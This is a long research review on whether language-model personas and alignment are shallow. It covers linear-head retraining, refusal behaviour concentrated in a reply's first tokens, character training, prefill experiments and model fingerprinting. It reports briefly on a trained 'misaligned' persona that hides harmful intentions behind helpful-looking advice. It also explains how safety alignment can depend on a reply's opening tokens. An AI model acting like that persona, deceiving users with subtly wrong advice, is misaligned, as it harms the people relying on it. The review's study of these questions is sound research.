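This plausibly explains why assistants repeat themselves. It explains less about their character, because a low branching factor shows only that the replies are similar, not what they are like. The nudging result is also less specific than it looks, because in another of the team's experiments, base models became more predictable as they wrote even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing the text so far with random tokens made them unpredictable again for a while. Models generally seem to become more predictable as they continue their own text, so a few words of pirate talk might narrow a base model's output just as much as "Sure" does.

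Some of the lost variety may come from the thoroughness of the replies rather than from their opening words. Lake and colleagues found that one long reply from an aligned model often covers useful points that the base model spreads over several shorter replies. An assistant that gives thorough replies will make much the same points each time.

### Retraining only the last layer

Chen and colleagues changed the model itself, but only where it turns its internal results into words. Prompts and supplied words change the model's input instead.

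When a model has processed a text x through all its layers, it has a list of numbers, f(x). A final matrix W, called the linear head, converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The researchers froze everything in the base model below the head and added an adjustment, ΔW, to the head itself. The scores were then

(W + ΔW) f(x).

They trained ΔW to make the resulting probabilities match those of the aligned model, by minimising the sum over all tokens of

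KL(P_aligned ‖ P_adjusted).

At each step, the adjusted model computes the same internal results from a given text as the base model, and can only turn them into different words. The effect can grow over a whole reply because the frozen layers then process those different words.

The experiment used Llama 2 as the base and Llama 2 Chat as the target. "Truthful" below means the share of answers that were both true and informative.

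| Size | Measure | Base | Base with new head | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | School mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B | Truthful | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 7B | Harm score (lower is safer) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B | School mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 13B | Truthful | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| 13B | Harm score (lower is safer) | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new head matched the aligned model on safety and toxicity. On average it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The KL divergence from the aligned model fell almost to zero in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, but a gap remained later. In the pastry problem, for example, the adjusted model opened with "To find the total cost" and worked out the price of each item correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

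Full recovery of safety is probably the best single result for the view that a persona is thin, because deciding what to refuse seems to depend on values. But f(x) may already contain the information that a request is dangerous, since a base model is trained on a great deal of text about crime and harm. The last layer would then only need to connect that information with "I cannot", so refusal could be easy to add without being stylistic.

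In the same experiment, the researchers also trained the base models on the LIMA examples, which include very few harmful requests. These models learned an assistant's manner without the refusals, and they became more willing to help with harmful requests. The harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63 for the smaller model and from 4.34 to 4.61 for the larger. The model with the new head had also learned from an assistant's replies, but it stopped helping with harmful requests entirely. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model picks up the values along with the style.

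It is also debatable whether a change to the head counts as superficial. The head is a single layer, but in the smaller Llama 2 it has about 131 million parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that, compared with other methods, retraining the head produced neither a compact change nor high accuracy. They also see no reason to define superficial knowledge as whatever a linear layer can use.

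Real post-training may not work this way. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on judgements such as whether a statement containing a negation is true. Simple classifiers could read the right answer from every model's internal states almost perfectly, but several base models didn't use that information when they answered. Post-training fixed this. As in the linear-head result, the knowledge was already present and only its use changed. But the change came from weights in the middle layers, and for a different judgement, whether a person or an AI had written a text, it came from early layers. So a new head can be enough to produce a behaviour even when post-training produced it by changing other layers.

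### How much training each part needs

Style also takes fewer examples to learn than skill does. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx trained Llama 3 base models on increasing numbers of worked problems and had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems, and accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples.

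"Format" here means splitting a problem into smaller questions and marking the final answer, which is much narrower than a persona's manner. Still, the result suggests that a model might sound just like a character after 100 examples but need thousands more to judge difficult cases as the character would. Apparently nobody has measured how these two abilities improve with the number of examples.

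Both findings fit the shortest-program measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model θ, it is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ },

where P is any program that can call on the model. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics. Going higher took far longer programs. The shortest useful programs were prompts, longer ones contained compressed training examples, and the longest contained new weights. So whether alignment counts as superficial depends on the score one asks for. The lengths are upper limits, because there is no way to compute the shortest possible program.

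Applying this to a persona would first require a way to score it. One sentence of instructions would probably be enough if the score covered only tone and greetings, but no one knows how long the instructions would need to be if it covered what the character recommends when honesty and kindness conflict. A short program wouldn't make the persona shallow. "Answer as Sherlock Holmes" is only 25 bytes, but it draws on methods, opinions and a manner of speaking that the model learned from many pages.

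### What nobody scored

The studies of URIAL, nudging and the linear head measured qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, not traits or values. Suppose two assistants advise someone who wants to leave a secure job to open a bakery. One urges them to go for it and the other tells them to save for a year first. Both replies could get full marks for helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they studied instruction following and didn't thoroughly test whether nudging can deal with differing human values.

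Some evidence suggests that the general assistant character is unusually easy to elicit from a base model. *The Assistant Axis* took the direction associated with the assistant from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. When completing sentences such as "I would describe myself as", the steered models used words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" more often, and they tended to speak as helpful humans. The association with being an AI seems to come later, in post-training. If so, an assistant's manner may be easy to produce because pretraining text is full of helpful people, and a stranger character could be much harder.

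Personality questionnaires could show whether URIAL shifts a base model's answers in the same direction as post-training. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that after post-training, models varied less in their answers and described themselves as more agreeable, open and self-controlled, and less neurotic. But questionnaires might overstate the effect of prompting, because a model can easily repeat a character description in its answers. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), one unmodified model chose "Feeling" over "Thinking" answers 63% of the time. Training it towards Feeling raised this to 82.6%, while prompting it to prefer Feeling raised it to 93.5%.

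Staying in character under pressure is harder. Maiya and colleagues gave their eleven personas to models through training, a system prompt or changes to the activations, then added instructions meant to make the models drop the persona. A classifier tried to identify the persona from each reply, and on average it did best with the trained models. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. All of these models had already been through assistant training. A base model has no assistant default to return to, and how one prompted with URIAL would behave under the same pressure is an open question.

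## Does a persona fade along a reply as refusal training does?

A refusal by Llama 2 Chat can run to more than 300 tokens, but post-training seems to contribute mostly to the first few. If personas worked the same way, a persona would be little more than a way of starting a reply, and the base model's tendency to continue in the same vein would supply the rest. Researchers have measured this effect directly for refusals, but for personas they have mostly tested later turns of a conversation, so comparing the two requires some care.

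### How a refusal opens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The aligned Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then started the base models' replies with phrases like these, let the models finish, and used GPT-4 to judge how many of the replies were harmful.

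| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B, harmful replies | Gemma 7B, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The apology alone prevented most of the harmful replies, presumably because text that answers a request with an apology usually goes on to decline it. Adding "but I cannot", which states the decision, prevented most of the rest. With that opening, the base models were about as safe on this test as their aligned versions.

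Qi and colleagues also measured where in an answer the aligned and base models differ. They paired each request with a harmful answer written by another model and computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at every position of that answer. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts its continuation much as the base model does. They call this shallow safety alignment, and a safeguard of this kind depends on the first few tokens of the reply.

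This is stronger evidence than the falling KL curve that Lin and colleagues found, because their base model was given the aligned model's text. Here, the harmful answers contain no refusal that could influence the base model, yet the two versions still make similar predictions.

The same measurement would work for a persona. A researcher could run a sarcastic model and its predecessor over plain text that neither wrote. If the sarcastic model still gave a jibe more probability than its predecessor did at the 200th token, its persona would not depend on a sarcastic opening.

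Qi and colleagues give two reasons for the concentration. People who write example replies for a model to imitate don't normally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reward learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful reply, so training rarely penalises what would follow. Both reasons concern which text the training covers. When the researchers added examples of replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the difference between the models extended to later tokens.

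Persona training covers more of the reply than refusal training does. An example reply from a sarcastic assistant can be sarcastic in its last sentence as well as its first, so the model can learn the persona from later tokens too. But those tokens nearly always follow a sarcastic opening, so the model gets little practice at becoming sarcastic partway through a plain reply.

### Why training changes the opening most

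A model that predicts each token from the text before it tends to continue in whatever direction that text has taken. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency autoregressive consistency. In its ideal form, for any small number ε there is a position in the reply after which

p(next token | prompt, reply so far) > 1 − ε,

where p is the base model's probability for the token that actually comes next.

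In training by imitation, the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient that raises that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. To use invented numbers, suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 2% as the first word of a reply to a harmful request, so 1 − p is 0.98. By the time the text reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" 97%, and 1 − p is only 0.03. The base model can already finish a refusal, so training mainly has to teach it to start one.

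Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for imitation and for direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference learning. If C limits how fast the model's scores respond to its weights, the later predictions change with the weights at a rate below C√(2ε), which is tiny when ε is tiny. They then show that the later predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The proof assumes that the model learns the opening, and it requires smaller training steps when there are more of them, so it applies when the weights don't move far in total.

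Real text is much less predictable than the ideal case. The researchers took 256 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one harmful reply, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. A probability of 0.5 leaves a push of 0.5, about half of what a completely unexpected word would get. The theory therefore explains why training should change the opening of a reply more than the rest, but not why it would leave the rest unchanged.

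Lyu and colleagues reasonably reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended writing, because many wordings of the same continuation share the probability. The choice among those wordings matters much more for a persona than for a refusal. "I'm afraid that's beyond me" and "I am not able to assist with that" both decline, but a persona's manner consists mostly of such choices. Training could use the probability that the base model leaves unassigned to keep adjusting a voice throughout a reply.

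The same tendency also makes some of that training unnecessary. Lyu and colleagues note that it keeps topic and style steady in harmless text, so a base model that reads two sarcastic sentences will probably write a third.

### Position and word type

Words such as "Sure" are typical of an assistant, and they also tend to come first. Lin's list of shifted words can't separate the effect of style from the effect of position. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a method for separating them in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, and apply it to refusals.

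They took a post-trained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and sampled 500 replies to harmful prompts. They then ran two copies of the model over those replies, one with an instruction to refuse in its prompt and one without. To measure how far the copies differed at each position, they averaged the KL divergences in both directions. The difference jumped within the first ten tokens and fell away after the 30th.

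To see whether particular words mattered beyond their place, they split each word's average divergence into two parts. If m(t) is the average divergence at position t over all replies, then for a word w

baseline(w) = the average of m(t) over the positions where w occurs

residual(w) = the average divergence where w occurs − baseline(w).

Suppose the average divergence is 2.0 at the first position and 0.1 at the 200th. "Hello" occurs only at the first position and averages 2.0, while "However" occurs only at the 200th and averages 0.9. Subtracting the average for each word's position leaves a residual of zero for "Hello" and 0.8 for "However". Position therefore accounts for all of the divergence of "Hello", even though its higher raw average makes it look like the more important word.

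In the actual data, the ten words with the highest divergence included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", along with formatting such as "Title" and the bold-text marker. For these words, the residual was larger than the baseline. Fu and colleagues conclude that the safety signal is concentrated in particular words as well as at particular positions.

The size of the residuals is less certain than that conclusion, because the team chose the ten words for their high divergence, which would favour large residuals even if some of them came from chance. A large residual at "Sure" may also mean only that the word is a good sign of a decision. The divergence there describes the choice between "Sure" and its alternatives, before the word is written, and "Sure" appears where the ordinary copy was about to comply and the instructed copy would have refused.

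This experiment compared one small model with and without an instruction to refuse, so its results are not a finding about personas. Its method would still be useful on the 2023 replies. A greeting can hardly appear anywhere but the start of a reply, but "However" and "Remember" can appear late. If those words still had large residuals deep into a reply, the shift would be tied to the words themselves. A persona would look much more like a refusal if the baseline accounted for nearly all of the shift.

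Fu and colleagues also say that imitation spreads its effect across the whole response, which seems to contradict Lyu's account, but the two results concern different distances. Fu's team compared a model trained by imitation with the instructed copy and found a gap all along the reply. Lyu's theorem limits how far training moves the later predictions from where they started. Training could change mostly the opening of a reply and still leave the model far from the instructed copy throughout.

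### How often the persona gets another chance

A refusal may need deciding only once, but a persona has further occasions to show itself. Suppose 6% of positions are shifted, which is about the rate that Lin and colleagues report, and that each position is as likely to be shifted as any other, independently of the rest. The probability that the next 50 tokens contain at least one shifted position is

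1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 0.95.

Fifty tokens is two or three sentences, so a reader could start almost anywhere in the reply and soon find a word that the base model would have been unlikely to produce.

The assumption of independence is wrong, though, because the difference between the models declines along the reply. If a reply of 250 tokens has 15 shifted positions and ten of them fall in the first 25 tokens, the other five are spread over 225 tokens, a rate of 2.2%. The probability that a 50-token stretch after the opening contains at least one then falls to about 67%. With only two shifted positions after the opening, it would be about 36%. Clustering lowers the probability further, since five shifted tokens in one closing reminder leave most of the rest of the reply without any.

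These splits are illustrative. The published curves show average ranks, probabilities and divergences along the reply, but not the share of shifted positions at each distance, which could fall faster or more slowly than the splits assume. If the decline is moderate, a persona would still have several chances to change the course of a reply.

But the calculation counts only how often shifts occur, not whether they express the persona. A shifted "However" late in a reply might introduce caution typical of the persona, or it might just connect two facts. A persona could also show at positions where the two models agree, because the base model is reading text that is already in character. Researchers have to remove the opening of a reply to find out whether the persona depends on it.

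### How Open Character Training works

Maiya and colleagues published the fullest experiments on trained personas in November 2025. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and wrote a constitution for each of eleven personas, which is a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, says that the assistant can joke about its own imperfections. Eight of the personas are mostly ways of behaving in conversation, such as being sarcastic, remorseful, impulsive, poetic or mathematical. The other three concern values more directly. "Flourishing" tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" hides harmful intentions behind advice that looks helpful.

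The first stage of training used preferences. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then made the in-character reply more probable relative to the plain one. Its loss for a pair of replies is

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y₁) / p₀(y₁)) − log(p(y₂) / p₀(y₂)) ] ),

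where y₁ is the in-character reply, y₂ is the plain one, p is the model in training and p₀ is the model as it was at the start. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the model can depart from its starting point. The log probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so a joke in the last paragraph enters the loss on the same terms as a joke in the first line. Nothing in the loss directs the change to the opening, though predictable tokens still produce less of it.

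In the second stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the model generated its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations, playing both sides in the same persona. The nonchalant Llama model expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two copies of a sarcastic model analysed watching paint dry in great detail. The researchers then trained the model to imitate all 12,000 transcripts.

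### What the character training changed

To measure character without asking the models to describe themselves, the team gave each model two randomly chosen traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The model had to adopt one without naming it and then answer an ordinary user's prompt. GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer displayed. The team used 25,000 such choices to calculate a rating for every trait, much as chess players are rated from their game results.

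Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between the three models' trait ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The constitutions describe only desired behaviour, but the trained models also avoided opposing traits, which Maiya and colleagues take as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the document as well as its wording.

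The convergence is impressive, but the list consists mostly of interaction styles, and the same model served as both teacher and judge. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges could make the results biased or circular, and they recommend human checks.

When the team told the models to drop the persona, using eight instructions across 500 prompts, their persona classifier still did best on average with the trained models. Changing the activations worked fairly well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. Models with both stages of training did better than those with only the preference stage.

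GLM 4.5 Air also judged the fully trained models' replies more coherent than those of prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Against models trained with only the preference stage, the fully trained models won 75 to 88% of comparisons. When the researchers made Llama sarcastic by changing its activations, one answer about vaccines ran on into long strings of hyphenated capitals, while the trained model mocked the user's internet research in normal sentences. A persona can evidently last through a reply without growing more extreme.

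Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing a model's manner more than its content. This fits the steroids replies but fits the misaligned persona poorly. The team tested the models on multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so the models wrote no replies. The misaligned Llama model's score fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 59.2% to 41.9% on a set of science questions. The loving version scored 65.3% and 58.4%.

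The misaligned constitution describes a model that gives plausible but misleading information, and many of its training replies were subtly wrong, so the fall may be an intended effect of the training. Some of it could also be general damage, because the same model lost about four points on two tests of common sense, and misaligned Qwen barely changed on MMLU. Still, a persona can't consist only of stylistic words if it affects which answer a model prefers when there is no greeting or hedge.

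### A second turn after a plain reply

The experiment that came closest to removing a reply's opening used a two-turn conversation. The original model, which had no character training, wrote the first reply. The user then said "Tell me more", and a character-trained model answered. The plain first reply was a cue for the trained model to keep sounding like a generic assistant.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many of a persona's replies the classifier finds with how often its guesses are right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among eleven personas would give about 0.09.

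| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference stage and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The models slipped back into the generic voice fairly often after the preference stage alone, but seldom did with introspection added. In a later reproduction, the LessWrong post *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* used the same classifiers on ordinary first replies and got 0.94, 0.86 and 0.91 for the fully trained models. The post presents these figures as matching the table above, although its test was easier because nothing in the conversation was out of character. The two sets of scores are nearly equal, so the personas seem to have resumed almost perfectly after the plain reply.

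However, they restarted in a new turn, which has its own opening. A sarcastic model can begin "Oh, there's more you want to know?" and the rest can follow from that, just as a refusal follows from "I cannot". The test therefore rules out a persona that depends on the first words of the conversation, but not one that depends on the first words of each reply.

It is also unclear why introspection helped. Maiya and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learns finer details of its character by describing them. But the introspective data also included thousands of later turns, all in character, whereas the preference stage, as they describe it, used replies to prompts. Practice at speaking in later turns could explain some of the improvement.

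Another difficulty is that the classifier learned to identify which of eleven personas wrote a reply, and a few rhymes or apologies would identify the poetic or remorseful one wherever they appeared in it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the persona lasted to the end of the reply or affected any advice. By contrast, *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of role-play in long interactions, instructs its judge to favour replies that fit a character's background, values and behaviour as well as its tone, even when they are less elaborate.

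### Larger models and firmer convictions

Maiya and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied the same training method to Llama 3.3 70B and measured something harder to imitate through wording alone. Their personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each, they collected false claims that the persona would have believed, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

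In each test, the conversation already contained the claim as the model's own statement. The user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the persona stood by the claim. The researchers compared character training with plain imitation of 300 in-character answers per persona.

After imitation, the models gave the right identity in 98.4% of answers to questions about who they were, and a judge scored their worldview at 86.8 out of 100 for being in character. Yet they defended the false claims only 14.2% of the time, while the character-trained models defended them 62.3% of the time. On questions whose answers depended on a claim, the character-trained models reasoned from it in 70.1% of cases, compared with 34.5% after imitation. Character-trained Qwen 3 8B defended the claims less often, at 41.6%.

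This is good evidence that how well a model sounds like someone can differ from how well it holds to their views. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, since character training differed from imitation in its data, teacher model and use of preferences. All these models were also given a description of the persona in their instructions during the test, so the prompt gave the claims some support. Each conversation also began in character, so the models had to maintain a position, whereas Maiya's models had to return to a voice they had lost.

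The evidence from models' choices is similar. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, the best of the trained versions of Gemma 4 31B made the intended cooperative choice more often than its teacher, which had the constitution in its prompt. Training also made the larger Gemma model too cautious about some favourable bets. Neither effect depends on how the model phrased its choice.

### Changing course inside a reply

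A prefill is text placed in a model's own turn for the model to continue, which allows a test where the model doesn't write its own opening. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefills to study small preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. Then they supplied roughly the first 25 words of a reply favouring the option the model had not chosen, stopped mid-sentence and let the model continue. In a second version, they supplied a complete earlier reply favouring that option, and the user then asked for a final answer.

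In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 continued a reply whose opening praised blockbuster games. It finished the point, then said that it leaned towards indie games itself because they take more creative risks. So a model can return to its own position partway through a reply that began by favouring the opposite one.

Opus 4.5 did not return to its own preference very often. In 12% of trials with text inserted in the current reply, it did so and, when asked afterwards, didn't identify any of the text as inserted. The figure was 28% when the text was in the earlier turn. These figures exclude trials in which it returned to its preference and also identified the insertion. A regression on nearly 20,000 trials showed almost no difference between the two settings in how often Opus departed from the supplied position. Those trials also included prefills that agreed with the model and prefills that other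 models had reworded. The open-weight models in the study mostly went along with the text they were given.

Whether a model returned to its own view depended mainly on the opinion in the prefill. Across the eight models tested, the odds of departing from the prefill's position were between 6.5 and 32 times higher when it opposed the model's preference. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a model has little reason to abandon an argument for what it already prefers. When another model reworded the prefill but kept its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would identify the text as foreign rose almost fivefold, but its tendency to change course hardly moved. If a model's dispositions were tied to its usual stylistic words, one would expect the rewording to affect them more.

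The study provides less evidence about personas than it might have, because Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded questions about persona. They wanted to distinguish recognizing inserted text from rejecting an opinion as out of character, which a model might do without noticing that anyone had inserted it. Preferring indie games is a minor character trait. Resistance to inserted text may also be separate from how well a model otherwise keeps to its character. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 follows its constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but is slightly more susceptible to prefills.

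A direct test could use the persona models that Maiya and colleagues released. The plain model, from before character training, would write the first 50 tokens of a reply to someone who wants to quit a secure job, and a character-trained model would finish it. A judge would see only the character-trained model's text and score its advice separately from its tone. Repeating this with openings of 10, 100 and 200 tokens would give a curve to compare with the one for refusals.

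### When the kind of text changes

The LessWrong post found a much larger loss of persona than the second-turn test did, and the loss was unrelated to distance into a reply. It gave ten of the personas tasks that required software tools and ended in an email, then ran the classifier on the body of the email. Scores fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55. Models with only the preference stage scored 0.18–0.26, and the original models were close to chance.

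The model was trained on chat data, so the persona may be partly tied to that format. The classifier was also trained on chat replies and might miss the persona if it comes across differently in emails. A commenter on the post suggested that the model suppresses its persona when writing emails. Similarly, a human assistant who writes a polite email for an employer may still be sarcastic otherwise, and reading only the email wouldn't show this.

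## Is a model still recognisable once its characteristic words are removed?

The persona classifier in *Open Character Training* could have relied on a few catchphrases or on everything in a reply. Removing one kind of feature at a time and testing again can separate these possibilities. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of this sort, but the test was designed to identify models rather than personas, so its results are only indirect evidence about character.

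GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 answered the same prompts between November 2024 and February 2025. A classifier trained on 10,000 replies from each model was right 97.1% of the time when tested on 1,000 more, where guessing would give 20%. Another classifier was trained on text from four small base models, which had continued passages of web text instead of answering requests. Guessing among those four would give 25%.

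### Taking a reply apart

| Text given to the classifier | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Without punctuation, markdown or other special characters | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Markdown only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% | 38.5% |
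| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

With only the first token of a chat model's reply, the classifier was right about half the time. That is a lot of information from one token, and it fits the earlier evidence that post-training changes openings most. But accuracy kept rising until the classifier had about 256 tokens, so later tokens contain further clues.

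Shuffling the words reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. This destroys the sentences and the order of the argument but keeps every word, including both content words and stylistic words such as "certainly". Shuffling the letters, which destroys the words as well, reduced accuracy to 39.1%. Most of the identifying information therefore seems to lie in which words a model uses and how often.

To see which words mattered, Sun and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier that only counted single words and pairs of words, and it still reached 85.5% accuracy. The phrases it relied on most were often transitions or emphasis: "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "here", "according to" and "based on" for Claude. This is the study's best evidence for the stylistic view, since Lin and colleagues found the same kind of words at shifted positions.

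This kind of ranking favours style for the same reason Lin's list of frequent words did. Some of the differences are also in words that readers wouldn't associate with personality. For example, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models, perhaps because it wrote more tersely.

Markdown headings, bold text and lists alone gave 73.1% accuracy, yet removing them together with all punctuation lowered accuracy by only two points. Much of the information in the formatting must also be in the words, so these percentages aren't shares of a whole. High accuracy after a removal shows that the remaining text is enough to identify the model, but the part that Sun and colleagues removed could have been enough too.

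### Changing the words themselves

Rewriting the replies comes closer than any of those steps to removing a model's characteristic words while keeping the rest. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the replies, translate them into Chinese or summarise them, and trained a new classifier on each set of rewritten texts. Paraphrasing and translation each lowered accuracy by about six percentage points from the 97.8% they report as the starting accuracy for these tests. They conclude that the meaning of a model's replies does more to identify it than the exact choice of words.

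One of the paper's example prompts shows how meaning could make a model recognisable. The user asks for a substitute for Brie in a recipe with beef and apple. ChatGPT and one of the other models both suggested Camembert, Taleggio and goat cheese. ChatGPT added Fontina and Havarti, while the other model added feta, blue cheese, mascarpone and ricotta. A paraphrase of the sentence about feta will still be about feta. Any faithful translation would also preserve a model's habits in choosing what to include, how much of it and in what order.

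A faithful rewrite preserves much of the style as well as the content. Hedges and contrasts survive when "may" becomes "might" and "however" becomes "but", and Chinese has ordinary words for both. A numbered list that ends with a friendly reminder usually keeps its numbering and its reminder. The researchers also retrained the classifier each time, so it could learn what ChatGPT's hedges look like after GPT-4o mini has reworded them. The 91.4% result therefore doesn't show that someone who knew ChatGPT's usual voice would recognise it in the paraphrase, and it doesn't separate content from style.

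Summaries are more informative here, because condensing a reply into one paragraph removes the layout and most of the hedges and pleasantries. Accuracy fell to 58.1%, still nearly three times chance. As a measure of content alone, this figure could be too high, because summaries may keep traces of tone, or too low, because they omit many of the smaller choices of content. The result still makes it unlikely that stylistic words are the only thing that distinguishes these models.

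### The same test on newer models

The chat models in that study are now about two years old. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar series of tests on eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4 31B. They used only 799 prompts and a simpler classifier, so accuracy started lower, at 81.4% (guessing would give 12.5%).

They first cut 15 words from each end of every reply longer than 50 words. This removes "Great question!" and many closing offers of help, but the classifier's accuracy fell only to 76.1%. It fell to 71.9% when they also removed the formatting, and to 67.0% without capitals, punctuation and emoji. When they had a model paraphrase the whole reply before making all these cuts, the classifier was still right 55.9% of the time.

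This paraphraser had instructions to preserve tone, formality, qualifications, uncertainty and the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists, so it kept much of what this report calls manner. A better paraphraser for the question of persona would keep the facts and recommendations and put everything else in one neutral voice.

Modarres and colleagues also tested 50-word passages from different parts of these heavily altered replies. Accuracy was about 22% for passages from the beginning or middle and about 27% for those from the end, so the models remain recognisable after the opening. Refusal training, by contrast, changes a model's output mostly in the first few tokens. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because the first distinguishes models from each other and the second distinguishes a model from its own base.

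The kind of task made a bigger difference. A classifier trained on other collections of prompts identified the model in 95.3% of replies that argued a case or gave advice, but in only 35.9% of replies that rewrote a supplied passage and 39.4% of replies that combined supplied notes. When the user provides the content, a model has fewer facts and recommendations to choose and less occasion for greetings, hedges and lists, so the drop could come from either. The high score for advice may reflect the model's values, which one would expect to show there, but nobody checked whether the classifier used the recommendations or the layout.

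Fingerprints also change between versions of a model. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, reran Sun's classifier on five model families. It scored 99.6% on the versions it was trained on, but 72.0% on later versions from the same families. If a developer keeps roughly the same character from one version to the next, then much of what the classifier learned was something other than that character.

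Their method trains a separate language model on each family's writing and checks which one best predicts a new text, token by token. Limiting how much any single token could count raised accuracy on unseen versions from 78.2% to 82.8%, but made almost no difference on familiar ones. Perhaps the most distinctive words change most from version to version, while weaker habits spread over many tokens persist. That would suggest that a family's signature runs through the whole reply rather than sitting in a few phrases.

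Current models remain easy to tell apart. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a classifier's scores on political analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large ranged from 0.945 to 1, where 1 is perfect. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), Tian separated even newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but found that a model's fingerprint depends on the conversation. When one model continued a conversation that another had begun, its replies moved towards the other's style. Rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style moved the replies towards that style instead.

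So part of what makes a model recognisable comes from the text in its context. Base-rank comparisons have the same problem. Tian did not test whether a model that picks up another's phrasing also picks up its judgement.

### Small words in human writing

Scholars identified human authors by their most common words long before language models existed. Mosteller and Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, a set of American political essays from the 1780s. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), they established that function words, which are frequent grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "upon", distinguish authors largely regardless of topic. Function words overlap only partly with stylistic tokens. "But" is both, "certainly" is only stylistic, and "of" is only grammatical.

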